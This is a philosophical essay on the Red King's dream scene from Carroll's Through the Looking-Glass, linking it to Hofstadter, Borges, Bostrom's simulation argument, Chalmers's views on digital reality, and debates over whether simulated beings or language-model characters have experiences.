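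Gardner's image of facing mirrors fits two people who *appear* in each other's dreams. If Alice is asleep in an armchair and a king is asleep on some grass, each can dream about the other without contradiction. Alice can even dream that the King is dreaming about her, whatever he is really dreaming about. Facing mirrors can also produce a long series of reflections without contradiction, because both mirrors would exist even if they reflected nothing.

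The picture no longer fits if each sleeper exists *only* in the other's dream. Then the mirrors would have to be nothing but reflections in each other, and the walls would be bare. In that case:

1. Alice exists only if the King dreams her, so she exists only if he does.
2. The King exists only if Alice dreams him, so he exists only if she does.
3. Both conditions hold if Alice and the King both exist. They hold equally well if neither does.

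The circle is therefore consistent, but it does not explain why either dreamer exists. Two playing cards can prop each other up, but only on a table. The circle also could not have started with one dreamer falling asleep, since neither could exist before the other.

Douglas Hofstadter gave a similar puzzle in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), without relying on Carroll's scene. The first of three authors exists only in a novel by the second, the second only in a novel by the third, and the third only in a novel by the first. Hofstadter's solution is that all three are characters in a novel by a fourth author outside the triangle. Borges made the same kind of joke in a story about Herbert Quain, an invented writer. The narrator claims to have taken "The Circular Ruins" from one of Quain's stories. The claim raises no puzzle, because Borges existed whether Quain did or not.

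### The author as dreamer

Carroll is likewise outside the circle of Alice and the King. Forster goes further and puts Carroll inside it as the Red King, just as Alfred Hitchcock appeared in his own films. Forster relies on a single hope, attributed to the White King, and concedes that even this case may not be unique, because an Eaglet in *Wonderland* bends its head "to hide a smile", which suggests an intention.

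If the King were Carroll, the brothers would be right that Alice owes him her existence, but wrong that she would go out like a candle without him. Carroll died in 1898, and readers still know who Alice is. The philosopher Amie Thomasson argued in *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999) that a character needs an author to come into existence, but afterwards needs only a surviving copy or someone's memory of the work. The grey man's son is closer to Thomasson's account than to the brothers' candle, since he still walks on fire long after his father has stopped dreaming him.

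González discusses a 1977 poem in which Borges has Alonso Quijano, the country gentleman who becomes Don Quixote, beg Cervantes to keep dreaming him. By then the character had outlived Cervantes by more than 350 years.

Borges also used *Don Quixote* to raise a doubt about his own readers. In the second part of the novel, Don Quixote is a reader of the first. Borges thought this disturbs us because it suggests that if characters can be readers, we may be characters. This is weak as an argument, because a novelist can put a reader in a book without affecting anyone outside it.

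Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted "The Circular Ruins" in *The Mind's I* (1981), with a commentary that quotes Carroll's scene at length. They point out that Descartes seems never to have considered that he might be a character in someone else's dream. They imagine a dream told from the point of view of a girl called Renée, who is not the dreamer. If Renée asks whether she is awake or dreaming, the right answer seems to be neither, because someone is dreaming her and she will be gone when the dreamer wakes. But they ask who would be receiving this answer if Renée doesn't exist. Tweedledee should have the same difficulty, since he gives his answer to Alice, who argues with him.

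## The scene and computer simulation, from 2003

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The computer has the role that the Tweedles give the sleeping King. Anthony Campbell makes this connection directly in *How to Tell if You Live in a Simulation*, an essay he last revised in May 2021. It opens with the conversation in the wood, from the news that the King is dreaming to Tweedledum's remark about real tears. Campbell treats the hypothesis as the modern, technological version of Alice's dilemma. If it is true, he writes, we are "creatures in someone else's dream".

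He groups Alice with Zhuangzi's butterfly and Calderón's seventeenth-century play *Life Is a Dream*, in which a prince comes to believe that his day at court was a dream. But Zhuangzi and the prince wonder whether they are dreaming, whereas a simulated being, like Alice, would be part of someone else's dream.

Campbell cites reports of poltergeists as evidence for the simulation hypothesis. He thinks some of them are hard to explain away and would make sense if the simulators had caused the disturbances. In a version from April 2021, he suggested that the simulators might plant such anomalies as clues, but he still thought the hypothesis "probably isn't true". By May he had dropped that verdict and preferred simulators to spirits as an explanation, though he admitted that this didn't make the hypothesis true.

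The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) gives good reasons to discount evidence of this kind in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. People hallucinate, misremember and cheat, so we should expect such reports even in an unsimulated world. And anyone able to simulate conscious people could probably stop them from noticing a fault, or edit their memories afterwards. Bostrom adds that our brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, however fantastic the dream. Alice, for example, talks with flowers and chess pieces without realising that she is dreaming.

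*We're all in the Red King's dream*, on the technology website Engadget, uses the scene more loosely. It quotes Tweedledee to introduce "self-referential realities", such as time-travel plots in which someone becomes their own grandparent. These fit Carroll's closing puzzle about whether Alice or the King dreamed it all better than they fit the Tweedles' claim.

### Counting simulated people

Bostrom published his simulation argument in 2003. It needs nothing from Carroll, but it gives a reason for taking a claim like Tweedledee's seriously. It concludes that at least one of these is true:

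1. Humanity will very likely go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with the technology to simulate whole populations.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning behind this is a piece of arithmetic, which David Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds, reconstructs. Let p be the share of civilisations that come to run simulations of their ancestors, and N the average number that each of those runs. Suppose that an average civilisation has H people before the posthuman stage, and that each simulation contains as many. Then for every H real people there are pNH simulated ones, and the simulated fraction of everybody is

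f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, and each of those runs a thousand, then pN is 1 and f is one half. If p rises to one in a hundred, pN is 10 and f is 10/11, or about 0.91. Bostrom expects N to be far larger than a thousand, because a mature civilisation would have enormous computing power. If N is a million, p must be below about one in a hundred million to keep f under one per cent. So either p is tiny, which would make the first or second alternative true, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

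Many simulations would cover less than a whole history, as Chalmers points out, but a large enough N makes up for that.

Bostrom goes from "most people like me are simulated" to "I am probably simulated" on the grounds that nobody can tell from the inside whether they are simulated. If all of these people guessed that they were unsimulated, most would be wrong. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability", without naming a figure, but doesn't conclude that we *are* in a simulation, because the evidence doesn't settle which of the three alternatives holds.

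Brian Weatherson, another philosopher, questioned this step in 2003. Some philosophers think that a person's evidence includes things in the world as well as experiences. On this view, if I am looking at a wooden desk, the desk itself is part of my evidence. A simulated copy of me has the same experience but no wooden desk, so I have evidence that the copies lack, even though they may outnumber me.

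Chalmers replies with an example about zoos. Suppose you are looking at a real zebra, but you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms. You shouldn't be confident that this one is real. Likewise, if you know that nine out of ten people with your experiences are simulated, seeing a desk shouldn't make you confident that you aren't. This seems right to me for reasoners of every kind, but it works only for someone who already accepts that most people with their experiences are simulated.

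### Counting dream figures

Tweedledee doesn't say how many people exist only in dreams, or explain how anyone could. This sets him apart from Bostrom, who gives a similar reason for denying that his argument is a sceptical one like Descartes's. Bostrom starts by supposing that the world is roughly as we think it is, and then argues from premises about what future technology will be able to do, whereas a sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to give it up. Bostrom says that if there were a few deceived brains in vats somewhere in the universe, we would have no serious reason to suspect that we were among them.

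Suppose the King's dream contains a hundred figures, including Alice, the brothers and assorted chess pieces. Someone who knew only that she was either the sleeper or one of the figures, and had no idea which, should be 99 per cent sure that she was a figure. But Alice can see the King snoring on the grass, so she knows that she isn't the sleeper. She is unsure whether he is dreaming her at all. If he isn't, she was never one of the hundred, and the number of figures makes no difference.

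The brothers would have a better argument if they counted all perceivers. Someone who dreams of three people a night for fifty years dreams of nearly 55,000. If each of them had experiences of their own, dreamed people would vastly outnumber sleepers, and anyone who couldn't tell which they were would have reason to worry that they were dreamed. The weak point is the assumption that dreamed people have experiences. Bostrom can at least point to what is known about computing, whereas people have long dreamed without any sign that the people in their dreams experience anything.

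In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) apply the counting argument to whether a person is dreaming. They say that people win a million dollars more often in dreams than in waking life, so a winner has some reason to think that she is asleep. By the same reasoning, Alice should conclude that she is dreaming, because she has just met a talking chess queen. Tweedledum and Tweedledee make a different claim, that she exists only in the Red King's dream.

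They also imagine an apparently all-knowing alien who tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is telling the truth. If it isn't real, you are dreaming it. Either way, you are dreaming, even though you can't trust what you hear in dreams. This argument doesn't work for Tweedledee. He isn't all-knowing, so he might be real and wrong, and if he is a dream figure, the dreamer might be Alice.

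Bostrom uses a similar argument by cases to answer critics who object that people in a simulation couldn't trust their evidence about computers. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and his argument works. Either way, one of the three alternatives is true.

### Real tears made of bits

Tweedledum also told Alice "you're not real". In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to three critics of his book, Chalmers by contrast defends the view that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. He also thinks that we can't know we aren't in one, and that a life in one can be good.

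His argument begins with physics, which describes things by their structure and by what they do. A photon is whatever plays the role of a photon in our theories. If we are in a simulation, some pattern of data plays that role, so photons exist and are digital. The same goes for larger things. A tear is something wet that runs down a face when someone is upset. If a pattern of data does this in Alice's world, her tears are real tears made of bits.

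Berkeley would also have called the tears real, but Chalmers rejects the idealist reason for this, that reality consists only of stable and coherent appearances. He thinks something beyond the appearances must explain why they are so stable, and in a simulation the explanation is what the computer is doing.

On this view the Tweedles could be right about dependence and wrong about unreality.

Terry Horgan, one of the critics, finds this hard to believe. He objects that a brain in a vat that seems to see a tree in a field is badly mistaken about its surroundings. He thinks we know from experience what space is, and that relations between pieces of data don't count as spatial. On his view, if Alice is in a computer, nothing there is a few feet away from her in the sense she means.

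Chalmers answers by comparing space with colour. An apple looks as if a simple quality of redness were spread over its skin. Physics has found no such quality, but it is still true that apples are red. Similarly, space looks absolute and Euclidean. Relativity showed that it is neither, but people can still be right about their height. He thinks that finding out space was digital would be another discovery of this sort.

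Christopher Peacocke, another critic, imagines a flat world of sounds in which a sound affects only others that are close to it in pitch. Pitch would then function in some ways like a third dimension without being one, so he concludes that functioning like space isn't enough to be space. Chalmers thinks that if our own world had always been like this, and pitch had also caused our experiences of the third dimension, we would say we had found out what that dimension consists of.

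I expect most people would agree with him about apples and be less sure about pitch, and nobody has shown where to draw the line between such cases. It is also unclear how far his argument applies to dreams. A detailed simulation keeps data about a cake dish while nobody is looking at it, but a sleeping king presumably doesn't keep track of the dish and just dreams it again when Alice looks down, so nothing lasting in his head may correspond to the dish. The simulations Bostrom has in mind are partly like this too. To save computing power, they leave out small or distant things and fill in the detail only when somebody looks.

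### Switching off

Turchin and colleagues define a simulation broadly enough to include the Red King's dream. By their definition, a simulation only has to produce the observations that a world would produce, with less computation than the observer expects. The possible hosts they list include superintelligent AI, aliens, God, and a human brain that is dreaming, daydreaming or telling stories.

They then ask how a simulation might end, as Alice would go out like a candle if the King woke. They argue that the most probable kinds would stop within hundreds of years or less, once they had modelled whatever their owners wanted to study. The exception is a simulation meant to bring the dead back to life. They admit that guessing which kind we might be in is very tentative, and their timetable is at least as tentative because it depends on the motives of unknown beings.

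They also report that a philosopher named Greene warned in 2018 against experiments to find out whether we are in a simulation. Greene argued that most would find nothing, but one that succeeded would spoil the simulation as a reconstruction of history, and its owners might then shut it down. Alice's plan to wake the King "and see what happens" is worse, since waking him would itself be the shutdown. But the danger Greene describes depends on owners who have a purpose and are watching, whereas the King has no known purpose and only noise is likely to wake him.

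Unlike a sleeper, an owner who is awake could also decide to keep the simulation running. Campbell suggested in his April version that simulators might feel obligations to the beings they had created, which would make it difficult "just to switch us off".

A simulation also differs from a dream in that it can be saved. Bostrom mentions that simulators could run a simulation again from a saved point. If they stopped Alice's world for a century and restarted it from the same point, she would finish her sentence and notice nothing. So switching off a simulated being is like putting out a candle only if the simulators never restart the simulation.

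*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) goes much further and argues that even a permanent shutdown would not kill anybody, provided that the simulation is closed to the outside. The paper treats what an observer should expect to experience next as a more basic question than what world she is in. If you stop a program that simulates a woman called Charlie, the Charlie on your screen ceases to exist. But the probabilities of her next experiences, given her present state, stay essentially the same, because they never depended on your computer. The paper compares a closed simulation to a film rather than a zoo, because destroying a film doesn't hurt its characters.

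On this theory, even if Alice is in the King's dream, she could be right that she would stay where she is if he stopped dreaming about her. But the theory requires the strong assumption that probabilities of experience are fundamental and that machines and brains do not produce experiences. Anyone who thinks the computer was producing Charlie's experiences will expect them to end when it stops.

### Whose experiences?

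If Alice has no experiences, nothing is lost *for her* when the King wakes, just as nobody dies when an artist paints over a portrait. His waking is a loss for her only if she has experiences that are hers rather than the King's, and would otherwise have had more of them.

A simulated person could have experiences only if computation can produce them. Bostrom assumes that it can, while Chalmers thinks this is uncertain enough that the conclusion of Bostrom's argument should include the possibility that it can't. McCabe, in *Universe creation on a computer*, rejects the assumption. He distinguishes a program that feeds illusions to someone who already exists from one that is supposed to create the person too, which is the difference between dreaming and being dreamed. He argues that the second is impossible because a computer's activity is a physical process in its components, and nothing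 objective connects that process with the people it is meant to represent.

He is right about some things, since a simulated storm leaves the computer dry, but a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like rain or more like adding, which determines whether a simulated person feels anything.

Taylor Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, also says no, for a different reason. Software can be paused, copied and restored from a backup, while living things go through time once and can't be reset. Belrose thinks this is what consciousness is about, so no software could have it. On this view, the saved point that seemed to protect Alice is evidence that there is no one to protect. I don't think the argument succeeds. If surgeons learned to restore a brain to yesterday's state, the patient would lose a day, but we wouldn't conclude that the patient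 had never felt anything.

The answer also affects the count. Turchin and colleagues point out that most simulated people might have no inner life, because behaviour could take less computing power to simulate than experience. If only one in a hundred has an inner life, then in the case where p is 0.01 and N is 1,000, there are 0.1 simulated perceivers for each real person instead of 10. The simulated share of perceivers falls from about 0.91 to about 0.09.

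Characters that language models produce raise the question in another form. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) compares such a model to an improvising actor who keeps many possible characters in play at once. A user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and take it in a new direction, so it is hard to say when a character has ended. In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether such characters have beliefs and desires. Jonathan Birch and others, whom Keeling and Street call illusionists, say that the characters have neither and are only projections in the user's mind. If so, the user is in the Red King's position, and closing the conversation does not end anyone's experiences.

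A figure in an ordinary dream is less likely to have a mind than a simulated being is. Forster assumes that imagined figures have no genuine inner states, and there is a physical reason to agree with him. Turchin and colleagues estimate that one human mind needs between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ operations a second. A large enough computer could run several minds at once, each with its own share of the machine, but the King has only one brain. Dreaming that Alice is crying is much easier for that brain than producing an Alice who really cries. To give her a mind as full as the King's, it would have to do her seeing, worrying and crying separately from whatever he was experiencing, and then do the same for the brothers.

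Turchin and colleagues list split personality alongside dreaming, and it may be the closest one brain comes to having a second conscious subject. If the King's sleeping brain could do something similar, Alice would have experiences of her own. Waking him would end them, so it would be reasonable for her to say "Hush!"
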